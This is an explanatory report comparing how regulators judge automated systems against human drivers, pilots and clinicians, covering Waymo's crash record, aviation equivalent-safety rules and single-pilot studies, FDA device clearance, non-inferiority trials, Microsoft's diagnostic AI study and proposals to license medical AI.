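These results cover only Waymo's cars, running a particular series of software releases in a handful of cities. Teoh and colleagues say that the results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has not yet operated. A competitor can't use Waymo's record to certify its own cars.

Waymo's safety record seems to carry over from one city to another. In its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, it had 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. It also had no serious-injury crashes, while average drivers would be expected to have 1.2 over the same distance, but a fleet only as safe as those drivers would have none about 30 per cent of the time.

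Waymo has been less successful on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from freeways after cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, which it called "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had done so (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

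The crash figures cover only ordinary streets, so the ban doesn't contradict them. But someone who knew only that Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes would not have expected the ban.

### Evidence after approval, and after an update

Crash statistics come too late to help with the first approval. By the end of 2022, two years after opening its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Waymo had driven less than a million of the miles in the IIHS study. Average drivers would have had about 0.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with none would have been almost no evidence of safety. Miles with a safety driver don't solve this problem, because the human may prevent the crashes that researchers want to count. Waymo itself describes the figures as a check after deployment and uses its safety case to judge whether a release is "safe enough."

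If a regulator treats each software release as a new driver, the count of miles restarts at zero with every update. At 4 million miles a week, a release that stays on the road for four weeks covers 16 million miles. If no serious injuries occur in that distance, that is enough to show that the release's rate of serious injuries is below the average driver's. Showing the same for deaths would take about eight months without a death.

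Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, arguing that separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Researchers have long done the same with other safety technology, such as automatic braking. Pooling is a reasonable way to judge the technology as a whole, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose the software used for the last 16 million of Waymo's 271.3 million miles had twice the injury-crash rate of earlier versions. It would have added about 11 crashes, raising the pooled rate from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, still 81 per cent below the human benchmark.

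## Replacing the pilot: equivalence in aviation

Airliners crash so rarely that an aviation regulator learns even less from early accident figures than a road regulator does. It has to approve a design before the aircraft carries paying passengers, and it assumes that a licensed pilot will handle whatever the design doesn't. When a manufacturer automates part of the flying, the regulator has to work out which of the pilot's duties the machine has taken over and what standard it must meet in performing them.

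### What the aircraft leaves to the pilot

*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) describes how the US Navy approves aircraft and pilots separately. Engineers review evidence about each part of an aircraft before clearing the whole for flight, which means that a qualified pilot can safely carry out the mission in it. A commanding officer decides who is qualified. Candidates must log enough hours and show that they know the procedures, but the officer won't sign until he or she also trusts the decisions they would make when something goes wrong. Costello, a naval officer, calls the first approval an engineering process and the second a trust process, and notes that an aircraft with no pilot goes through only the first.

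This matters little for what Costello calls automation, in which a system carries out actions defined in advance, such as holding an altitude. Navy jets can land themselves on a pitching aircraft carrier, and the existing process still works because the pilot remains responsible. He uses autonomy to mean responding to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. The Navy had no approved way to certify autonomy, so he tried to devise one.

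Costello chose the task of landing a helicopter in a confined area, such as a field beside a road or a gap between buildings. Navy pilots check the site's size and slope, the wind, the elevation, the escape route and the engine power available. He wrote the decision out as a formal specification and analysed it with theorem-proving software. One property he specified was that a site is invalid if its wind or elevation is outside the limits. The resulting protocol has eight assessments and therefore 2⁸, or 256, possible outcomes, all of which he listed.

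He then analysed flight tests of an autonomous cargo helicopter. It landed itself in a field and at a mock military base, and testers drove a golf cart into one landing site to see whether it would break off its approach. The system could do the job under controlled conditions but failed in situations its designers had not anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. Newer software may well do better than it did in these tests, which are several years old, but a specification can still cover only what its author foresaw.

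### Equivalent to a rule

Aviation law already has an equivalence test, but it compares a design with the safety requirements it fails to meet, rather than with a person. Under the US regulation *14 CFR 21.21*, a manufacturer can obtain a type certificate for a design that does not meet some airworthiness requirements if those provisions are "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". The aircraft must also have no feature that makes it unsafe for its category.

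Suppose a rule requires a warning light for an unlocked cargo door, and a manufacturer instead fits a device that prevents take-off until the door locks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would ask whether the device protects the aircraft as well as the light would. It would not need to know how often pilots notice the light, although whoever wrote the rule presumably assumed that they usually do.

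The same comparison applies where the rules have gaps. The FAA can write special conditions for an unusual design, and the standard for them is a level of safety equivalent to that in the existing regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Designation of applicable regulations*, 2010). For kinds of aircraft that have no standards of their own, the FAA can choose criteria equivalent to those for other aircraft (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

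A pilot's task is now entering the design of Embraer's E195-E2 in this way. According to *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026), the FAA proposed special conditions for the jet's automated take-off system in October 2026. Embraer describes the system as the first for commercial passenger jets. The conditions cover how much runway the aircraft may need, given variation in the speed at which its nose lifts, called the rotation speed. When a human flies the take-off, that variation comes from the pilot. The FAA can regulate the system's variation without first deciding whether the system is as good as a pilot.

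One-off decisions like these can become general rules. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FAA proposed adding frequently used approvals to its design standards for airliners. A bill in the U.S. Congress would also have the agency turn recurring findings of equivalent safety into stable policy. After enough of these changes, a manufacturer may be comparing its design with a rule that already assumes automation.

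### From "see and avoid" to "detect and avoid"

Engineers have quantified the duty to avoid other aircraft more fully than any of a pilot's other duties. American flight rules require pilots to keep a lookout so they can see and avoid other aircraft, and to stay "well clear" of any that has the right of way. The rules don't define "well clear" in feet, so pilots judge the distance themselves.

A drone has no pilot on board to watch for other aircraft, so its makers use "detect and avoid", in which sensors find other aircraft and software steers away from them or advises a pilot on the ground. Costello notes that most work on certifying autonomy concerns rules of this kind, because a requirement such as keeping 1,000 feet from other aircraft is easy to define and involves no judgement.

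Engineers first have to give "well clear" a numerical definition. Distance alone won't do, since a kilometre is plenty between two balloons and very little between two jets, so a definition can combine distance with time. Using round figures invented for illustration, suppose that two aircraft are no longer well clear when all of these are true:

1. they are less than 30 seconds from their closest approach;
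2. they are on course to pass within 3,000 feet of each other horizontally;
3. they are less than 500 feet apart vertically.

Suppose also that a drone needs 20 seconds to confirm that another aircraft is there, choose a manoeuvre and turn. It must then detect the other aircraft at least 50 seconds before the closest approach. For two aircraft meeting head-on, the distances are:

| Closing speed | Limit of well clear (30 s) | Latest detection (50 s) | Apparent wingspan of a light aircraft at latest detection |
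|---|---|---|---|
| 150 knots | 2.3 km | 3.9 km | A third of the Moon's width |
| 300 knots | 4.6 km | 7.7 km | A sixth |
| 450 knots | 6.9 km | 11.6 km | A tenth |

The last column shows what a pilot would have to spot to do as well. The wingspan is 11 m, and from the front most of that is thin wing. Two aircraft on a straight collision course also stay at the same angle to each other, so the other aircraft is harder to notice because it doesn't move across the windscreen. In flight trials, pilots who had no warning of approaching traffic often failed to see it in time. A sensor that meets the numerical definition may therefore do much better than the human lookout it replaces.

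Engineers summarise the benefit of such a system as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = near-collisions with the system ÷ near-collisions without it

They estimate it by simulation, because real near-collisions are too rare. The method runs roughly as follows:

1. Build a statistical model of how aircraft meet, using radar recordings of real traffic.
2. Draw a large number of encounters from the model and let both aircraft continue without reacting.
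3. Run the same encounters with the system, including its sensor errors and delays.
4. Count the near-collisions in both sets and divide.

Suppose that 1,000 of the simulated encounters end in a near-collision when nobody reacts. With the system, 80 of those still end in a near-collision, and 20 other encounters become near-collisions because the drone turns into the path of an aircraft that would have missed it. The total is 100, so the risk ratio is 100/1,000, or 0.1.

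A ratio of 0.1 compares the system with an aircraft that never reacts. To claim equivalence to a pilot, engineers have to run the same encounters with a model of human eyesight. If pilots would see and avoid the other aircraft in 600 of the 1,000 cases, their risk ratio is 0.4, four times the system's.

That average can hide a group of people for whom the system is worse than a pilot. Many systems rely on the other aircraft's transponder, a radio that reports its identity and height, and some gliders and older light aircraft don't carry one. Suppose aircraft without transponders account for a tenth of the potential near-collisions. If the system prevents 95 per cent of the rest but cannot detect these aircraft, its risk ratio is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.145. That is still lower than the pilot's 0.4, but someone flying a glider without a transponder would be safer meeting an aircraft with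 a human pilot, who might see the glider. A regulator could deal with this by setting a separate limit for aircraft without transponders, or by requiring a radar or camera that can detect them.

The measurement also covers only part of what a lookout does. A pilot scanning the sky for traffic may notice a thunderstorm, a flock of birds or smoke over the runway, and a risk ratio for collisions does not include the benefit of noticing these hazards.

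### One pilot at the controls

Airliners have two pilots, and manufacturers have proposed that one could fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether such flights could be as safe as those with a crew of two at the controls throughout. The study also considered a more distant idea, a single pilot for the whole flight.

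*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large opinion survey and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. In the experiments, one pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed. The researchers concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

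A pilot who collapses is the most obvious danger. More than half of such incapacitations cannot be predicted at a medical examination. Rutten and colleagues cite a simulation study in which a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice, and they conclude that any monitoring system should do about as well. They found none that was accurate enough. A colleague in the next seat can see closing eyes, sweating or a change in skin colour, and can ask what is wrong. Software that looks for illogical commands has few inputs to check during a cruise, when the pilot may have no reason to touch the controls for an hour.

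Waking the other pilot doesn't restore a full crew at once, because sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. In the worst case, an airliner cruising at 450 knots would cover about 500 km after the first pilot collapsed before the second was fully alert. The autopilot could probably fly that far on an uneventful night, but not if the pilot had collapsed while dealing with a fire. One of the researchers' own experiments found that sleep inertia had no effect on how crews performed after an interrupted rest, though it had few participants. In a separate experiment on equipment failures, most pilots had difficulty obeying a rule that kept them out of decisions for the first 15 minutes after waking, so a captain who wakes to an emergency is unlikely to stay out of them.

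Two pilots also check each other's work. In one simulated failure, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Rutten and colleagues think an aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but they found no solution for the rest.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. If a pilot makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 100 decisions and a colleague catches nine-tenths of them, 1 uncaught mistake remains per 1,000 decisions. If software replaces the colleague and catches nine-tenths of the mistakes in predictable tasks, where half of all mistakes occur, but none of the others, 5.5 remain. To match the two-pilot rate, the lone pilot would have to make far fewer mistakes or the software would have to handle decisions that nobody had foreseen.

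The last obstacle is that a pilot alone at the controls cannot leave to use the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, which is less than the 150-minute rest period.

Crews already fly with one alert pilot for short periods. European guidance permits a pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes for recovery. The study counted these naps as part of normal operations. The new concept arguably extends a risk regulators have already accepted, but the naps are much shorter than the rest periods it would allow, and the sleeping pilot is an arm's length from the other.

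Manufacturers were also unwilling to give the researchers details of the cockpit systems that would support a lone pilot, so nobody outside could estimate how well those systems work. The study therefore doesn't prove that flying with one pilot is more dangerous, but it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturers, who have not met it. EASA similarly concluded only that equivalence "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpit designs.

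EASA now plans to introduce the new technology, such as alertness monitoring, in cockpits that still have two pilots. This is a good way to find false alarms, since the second pilot can report that the first was well. It will produce evidence about real collapses much more slowly because they are rare.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA's latest paper on artificial intelligence, published in June 2026, covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA's first proposed regulations on AI, however, deal only with systems that assist people or work with them. In December, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a pilots' campaign to keep two pilots on every flight deck. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes Sara Nelson, who leads an American flight attendants' union, as saying "one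 pilot means no backup". The study's findings on incapacitation and cross-checking support this objection, although unions also have jobs to protect.

For about 40 years, FAA exemptions allowed specially trained pilots to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, though the jets' design approval called for two pilots. The FAA rescinded the exemptions in September after finding "widespread non-compliance", according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). The decision affects roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). The exemptions replaced the second pilot with extra training, and nothing in the aircraft compensated when that training was poor.

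### The case against calling it a pilot

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, lists "Avoid Personification" among its principles, meaning that engineers should treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". In the FAA's view, AI can perform autopilot functions and change what the crew does, but it cannot be a copilot or any other member of the crew. The document also avoids speaking of trust in AI, though trust is what a naval commander looks for in a pilot.

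The FAA gives two reasons not to describe a machine as an artificial colleague. First, when a machine takes over a task, responsibility for the task passes from the operator to the designer, and calling the machine a colleague obscures this. Second, a machine that does a human job in normal conditions still malfunctions in ways that are "notably different" from a person's. A pilot who expects it to behave like a colleague may misread what it is doing, and nobody can reason with it in an emergency.

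This is almost the opposite of NHTSA's approach in its 2016 letter to Google, which treated software as the driver so that rules written for humans could apply to it. The FAA starts from its existing rules for equipment, under which the designer must show that a system performs its intended function and that its failures are tolerable. (Engineers still don't know how to show this confidently for software that learns from data, according to *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026).)

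A machine that isn't called a pilot may still have to be compared with one. If its intended function used to be the pilot's, somebody has to decide how well the machine must perform it, and the human record is an obvious place to look. Vertical's opinion article *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* points out that this is difficult because pilots' abilities vary so widely. The comparison is easier for a single function. Designers can use the 90 seconds that a pilot takes to notice a colleague's collapse as a target for an alarm, without implying that the alarm resembles a pilot in any other way.

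Some of the FAA's ideas still resemble licensing. For systems that keep learning in service, the roadmap suggests that new rules might require recurrent certification, much as a private pilot must fly with an instructor every two years. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) offers terms for automation that fit the agency's policies for both aircraft certification and pilot ratings. The two sets of policies have to fit together because a pilot needs no training for a task the aircraft always performs, but a great deal for one it may hand back without warning.

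### Landing without a licence

Garmin's Autoland can already land an aircraft when no pilot is able to help. The FAA first approved it in 2020, on a small Piper turboprop. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can activate automatically if the pilot stops responding. It selects an airport, broadcasts the planned landing by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. The FAA approved it as part of the aircraft, so it doesn't need a pilot's licence.

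The relevant human comparator for Autoland is a passenger who has never flown. An airline pilot who landed safely only 19 times out of 20 would be disastrously unsafe, but an emergency system with that record would save almost everyone who would otherwise have died after a flight's only pilot lost consciousness.

That argument holds only if the system doesn't take control on ordinary flights. The FAA VAIL Project, which concerns automatic safety systems, explains why such a system can't depend on the pilot's permission to take control. A disoriented or unconscious pilot can't give a sensible answer, and a pilot handling an emergency has no time to press another button. But a system that needs no permission can also take control from a healthy pilot. If pilots collapse on 1 flight in 100,000 and the system activates by mistake on 1 in 10,000, it will interrupt ten healthy pilots for every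 sick one it replaces. Certification then has to cover those ten flights too, and on them the system must again be compared with a competent pilot.

Any system meant to automate whole flights is compared with a human pilot. Merlin, an American company, has sought approval for its Merlin Pilot system, which would initially work alongside a human crew. Despite the system's name, the FAA would be approving it as equipment, and the people who design and maintain it would answer for its mistakes.

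## Comparing medical AI with clinicians in trials

Most medical AI in the United States reaches the market because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, finds it "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device. This clearance doesn't establish that the AI diagnoses as well as a clinician, though the phrase could easily suggest it. Aviation uses a similar phrase, "equivalent level of safety", to compare a design with a rule rather than with a pilot.

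### Equivalence to an earlier device

American law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of class III devices, the riskiest, normally have to run clinical tests. Makers of class II devices can usually take a quicker route called 510(k), in which they compare the new device with a "predicate", a device already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also either have the same technological characteristics or be as safe and effective without raising different questions of safety and effectiveness.

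*Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) reports that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices the FDA had authorised, or 96 per cent, took this route. Only 16 were in class III.

A device cleared through 510(k) can serve as the predicate for the next one, so the comparisons form chains. Kim traces the chain behind WRDensity, AI software for assessing breast density that the FDA cleared in 2020. The chain goes back through products without AI to 1991, when the agency's records of it end. Such a chain can form without any manufacturer having to compare its product with a radiologist. Small losses in accuracy can also add up. If each device is 1 percentage point less accurate than its predicate, the device ten steps along is 10 points less accurate than the first.

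Similar technology is also weaker evidence of similar performance for AI than for a catheter. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained a language model, changing only the random starting values of its last layer. The resulting models' accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

The 510(k) statute lets FDA reviewers request data when they need it to judge equivalence, so Kim overstates in describing it as having no testing requirements. But the public sees little of that evidence. According to a 2024 study that Kim cites, manufacturers disclosed a clinical trial for only 3 per cent of authorised AI devices. Manufacturers presumably tested some of the other devices on stored images, which can be informative if the test is well designed.

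### Readers, cases and a reference standard

Researchers who want to compare software with clinicians usually run a reader study. In outline, they:

1. collect cases that the developers did not use, preferably from other hospitals;
2. establish the right answer for each case independently of both the software and the clinicians in the study;
3. ask several clinicians to judge every case without seeing the software's answers;
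4. run the software on the same cases and compare the scores.

Testing on new cases matters because software often does worse on data its developers did not use. In a 2022 review that Kim describes, 70 of 86 AI systems for radiology were less accurate on outside data. The drop was no more than 5 per cent for about half of the systems, but over 20 per cent for a few.

The reference standard, the answer counted as correct, might come from a biopsy, a year of follow-up or a panel of specialists. If a panel sets it, the panel's mistakes limit what the study can show. A perfect system would score only 95 per cent against a panel that was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, because researchers would record its correct answers in those cases as errors.

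A study needs several clinicians because their accuracy varies. If five radiologists read the same large set of scans and score 82, 86, 88, 90 and 94 per cent, their average is 88, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average radiologist runs from about 82 to 94. Adding more scans would hardly narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from which radiologists took part. A manufacturer who recruited only the lowest scorer could claim that software scoring 85 per cent beats a radiologist, even though the other four all scored higher than the software.

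### How much worse still counts as equal

No trial can prove that software and clinicians are exactly equally accurate, because chance always leaves some uncertainty. Researchers instead decide beforehand how much less accurate the software may be and still count as equal, which is called the non-inferiority margin. The software passes if even the least favorable end of the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is within this margin.

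Take a trial in which clinicians diagnose 400 patients and get 90 per cent right, while software diagnoses another 400 and gets 88 per cent right. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 400 + 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.3 points, on either side of the observed difference, so the software could be anywhere from 6.3 points worse to 2.3 points better. It passes if the margin is 10 points but fails if the margin is 5.

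The design of the trial matters as well. In the table, the clinicians always score 90 per cent and the software 88.

| Design | Software could be worse by | Margin of 10 | Margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 400 patients | 6.3 points | Pass | Fail |
| Two groups of 900 patients | 4.9 points | Pass | Pass |
| The same 400 patients, 28 of whom both misdiagnose | 4.8 points | Pass | Pass |

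In this example, testing the AI and the clinicians on the same patients works slightly better than using separate groups more than twice as large, because neither side can get easier patients by chance. This is one reason reader studies give everyone the same cases.

"Non-inferior to clinicians" means little without the margin. Under a margin of 10 percentage points, a system could be called non-inferior despite the possibility of up to 100 extra wrong diagnoses for every 1,000 patients. That might be reasonable in a district with no specialist, where the alternative is no diagnosis, but it would be hard to defend in a hospital that planned to replace its specialists.

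The choice of cases can also hide a weakness. If software is 8 points worse than clinicians on difficult cases and equally good on easy ones, the average gap will be only 2 points in a trial where three-quarters of the cases are easy. A regulator should ask for separate results on difficult cases, with enough of those cases to make the results reliable.

### A fixed threshold instead of a doctor

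In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends that the patient either see an eye specialist or be screened again later.

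The developers had to show that the software exceeded minimums set in advance for sensitivity and specificity, not that it matched an eye doctor. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software detects, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

If the limit for sensitivity were 80 per cent, for example, software that detected 176 of 200 people with the disease would pass, because its sensitivity would be 88 per cent, with a lower confidence bound of about 83.5 per cent. It would pass whether eye doctors typically detected 75 per cent or 95 per cent of cases. With a fixed limit, the regulator doesn't have to choose a representative doctor, and the limit doesn't change when doctors improve. But somebody still has to justify the number, probably by asking how well doctors do.

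The FDA has since cleared other autonomous systems for the same disease, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. These systems do one narrow job, and most of the AI devices the FDA has cleared leave the diagnosis to a clinician.

That division of labour can fail in practice. Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke checks brain scans for signs of a stroke and notifies a physician, who is supposed to make the diagnosis. Kim worries that physicians who find the alerts usually right will start to treat them as diagnoses. The software would then be used for diagnosis without anyone having compared its diagnoses with a doctor's.

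### Microsoft's simulated patients

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that tested an AI system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), on the whole process of reaching a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases. Physicians scored 36 per cent when they could use textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent when they could not. On more typical cases from emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent.

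The patients existed only as text. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, describe how they turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations:

1. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient.
2. It asks questions or orders specific tests. A language model called the gatekeeper, which has the full report, reveals only what was requested.
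3. If the report doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, so that a missing result can't serve as a hint.
4. The doctor or system commits to one diagnosis.
5. A second language model scores it from 1 to 5 against the published diagnosis, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

Doctors checked both language models. They reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis. They also marked 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the automatic marking on five. In four of those five, they thought the automatic marking was too strict.

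Because the journal's cases are online, an AI model might have seen the answers during training. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases hidden during development, and the journal published most of these after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on them as on the older cases, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the early results.

### Whether generalists were the right comparator

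For the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The researchers barred them from using search engines or other outside sources, fearing that the physicians would find the published cases.

The later figures show how much such conditions affect the comparison. Access to references raised the physicians' score on the hard cases from 22 to 36 per cent, which reduced MAI-DxO's lead from 61 points to 47. On the emergency cases, the lead was 33 points. Both leads are still far too large for any reasonable non-inferiority margin to affect the result.

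The human physicians worked without colleagues, though a generalist would not normally have to solve these cases alone. Nori and colleagues point out that a family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests. They ask whether AI should be compared with one physician or with a hospital's whole team. MAI-DxO works "much like a panel of doctors", according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). In the 2025 version, one language model played five roles, including a doctor who challenged the leading theory and another who objected to wasteful tests.

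The original hospital team cannot serve as the comparator, because the published diagnosis is the answer key and the team would score 100 per cent by definition. Researchers would have to give the same cases to new teams of specialists, which would be expensive but feasible.

There is still a good case for comparing the AI with generalists, because they are often the only doctors a patient can see. For a clinic several hours from the nearest hospital, the study compares roughly the options that are actually available.

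But the generalists' score of 36 per cent on the hard cases is a poor standard for approval. Nobody would license a system with that accuracy to diagnose such patients unaided. The 47 per cent on emergency cases is also surprisingly low, perhaps partly because the study gave credit only for naming the disease, whereas an emergency doctor's main job is to decide who is in danger and what to do next.

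The hard cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms, which could matter a great deal in ordinary practice. Among 1,000 tired patients, perhaps 5 have a rare disease. Software that detects 4 of them but wrongly suspects the disease in 10 per cent of the others would raise about 100 false alarms. A family doctor who detects only 2 but wrongly suspects it in 1 per cent of the others would raise about 10. In a study of only sick people, the software would look twice as good as the doctor.

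The simulation also left out much of a doctor's work. Nobody had to examine a frightened child or notice that a patient was hiding something. The researchers estimated what each test would cost, but not the pain, risk or delay it would cause. Since no real patient received treatment, the study can't show whether better diagnoses would have led to better health.

### Trials with real patients

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested a model from OpenAI on the records of real emergency patients. They tested it at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission, giving it only the information recorded by then. Overall it outperformed two experienced physicians, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). The hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's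 answers could not affect their care. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, advises treating such models as aids until researchers have tested them prospectively, on patients whose diagnosis is not yet known.

Large prospective trials exist for narrower tasks. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening by radiologists who used AI detected more breast cancers than standard screening, in which two radiologists normally read each scan without AI. The trial is strong evidence for radiologists using AI in this way, but it tested them together, so it can't show that the software alone equals a radiologist.

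EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a prospective study of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess but has given no start date. Patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The researchers will also need to find out later what was wrong with each patient. If they measured only how often the system agreed with the physicians, it could never score higher than the physicians, and it would be marked wrong whenever it avoided one of their mistakes.

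## Proposals to license AI as a medical practitioner

Some researchers and lobbyists want governments to license general-purpose language models much as they license doctors, with an examination, a period of supervised work and limits on what the model may do. They argue that such a model has more in common with a doctor than with a medical device such as a catheter. A model accepts any question a patient can type and may answer the same question differently at different times, whereas IDx-DR, software that screens for eye disease, takes one kind of photograph and gives one of two answers.

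### Why general-purpose models strain device law

Under American device law, a manufacturer states what its product is for and the FDA reviews evidence about that intended use. For software, the evidence usually comes from tests on a representative sample of inputs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency thinks such sampling may be impractical for generative AI, because people could ask a model so many different things and get so many different answers.

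The difficulty is the number of possible patients. If a patient may or may not have each of 20 symptoms and past illnesses, there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, combinations, even before allowing for age, other medicines or how the patient words the question.

Conventional software that gets a case right will normally get it right again, but a language model may not, so testers have to repeat cases. A model's replies can also change in kind during a conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's advisory, gives the example of a tool that begins with general information and becomes more directive with each reply. If the manufacturer described this tool as an information service, the description would be accurate at first but perhaps not later in the conversation.

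So far, companies have fitted generative AI into device law by narrowing what it does. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc, whose AI follows up with patients between visits. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the product converses like a language model but follows a fixed protocol underneath, with a clinician supervising. This example shows that the 510(k) route can handle a narrow function, but a company that wanted to sell software as a general practitioner would have no obvious predicate device to compare it with.

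### The licensing proposals

In November 2025, Bressman and colleagues argued for licensing clinical AI. In May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* that a system be required to score at or above the human median on all three US medical licensing examinations, and then to work under supervision.

Requiring a median score on all three examinations is much stricter than requiring a pass, because most candidates pass and the median is well above the pass mark. At most half of all doctors could meet this standard, and probably fewer, because some do well on one examination and badly on another. But language models are well suited to examinations. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score in 2023. The supervised stage would therefore probably screen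 out more bad systems than the examinations would.

A more permissive proposal comes from the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir. In September 2026 it published version 2.1 of its AI Clinical Services Act, a model bill for state legislatures. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions this year but did not pass them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a critical article by the physician Azra Bihorac, sets out the terms:

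1. The state licenses a company to deliver clinical services through AI, including diagnosis and prescription without a human supervising each case.
2. A new company receives a provisional licence for two years.
3. If the state does not decide on an application within 90 days, the company gets the provisional licence automatically, on its own sworn statement.
4. The company gets a full licence when its AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".
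5. The state may not materially restrict what licensed AI does unless two-thirds of an advisory board, appointed by the governor, agree.

The third term has no parallel in the licensing of doctors, who cannot start treating patients just because their exams were not marked on time. The comparator in the fourth resembles the one American courts use in malpractice cases, where witnesses explain what a prudent doctor would have done. A court applies it to a single decision, but a licensing office would have to apply it to thousands at once and choose how many imprudent ones to allow.

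The Cicero Institute argues that oversight should protect public health, not the economic interests of the existing professions. Bihorac replies that some of the bill's provisions, such as a cap on some damages, serve the economic interests of AI companies. Both points are fair, but neither shows whether patients would be better off.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, also uses the word "licensure" in a framework it published in October. According to Nonalgorithmic, a footnote defines the term as permission for an AI system to work in a defined clinical capacity, and "not licensure to practice medicine". The AMA has since adopted a policy with the same message, as the title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* suggests, and the answer is "Not AI". The AMA would thus license one function of a system, whereas the Cicero Institute would license a company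 as a healthcare provider.

The table compares these proposals with an American doctor's licence.

| Part of the licence | Doctor | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Three national examinations | Human median or better on the same three (Bergman and colleagues) |
| Supervised practice | At least a year of hospital training | Supervised deployment (Bergman and colleagues); two-year provisional licence (Cicero Institute) |
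| Scope | Any branch of medicine, within one state | A defined clinical capacity (AMA); anything up to fully autonomous care (Cicero Institute) |
| Renewal | Every few years, usually with continuing education | Authority lasts only while performance does (AMA) |
| Discipline | State medical board can suspend or revoke | State can fine the company or withdraw its licence (Cicero Institute) |
| Liability | Patients can sue the doctor | Company, with some damages capped (Cicero Institute); developer, health system and doctor, each for their own part (AMA) |

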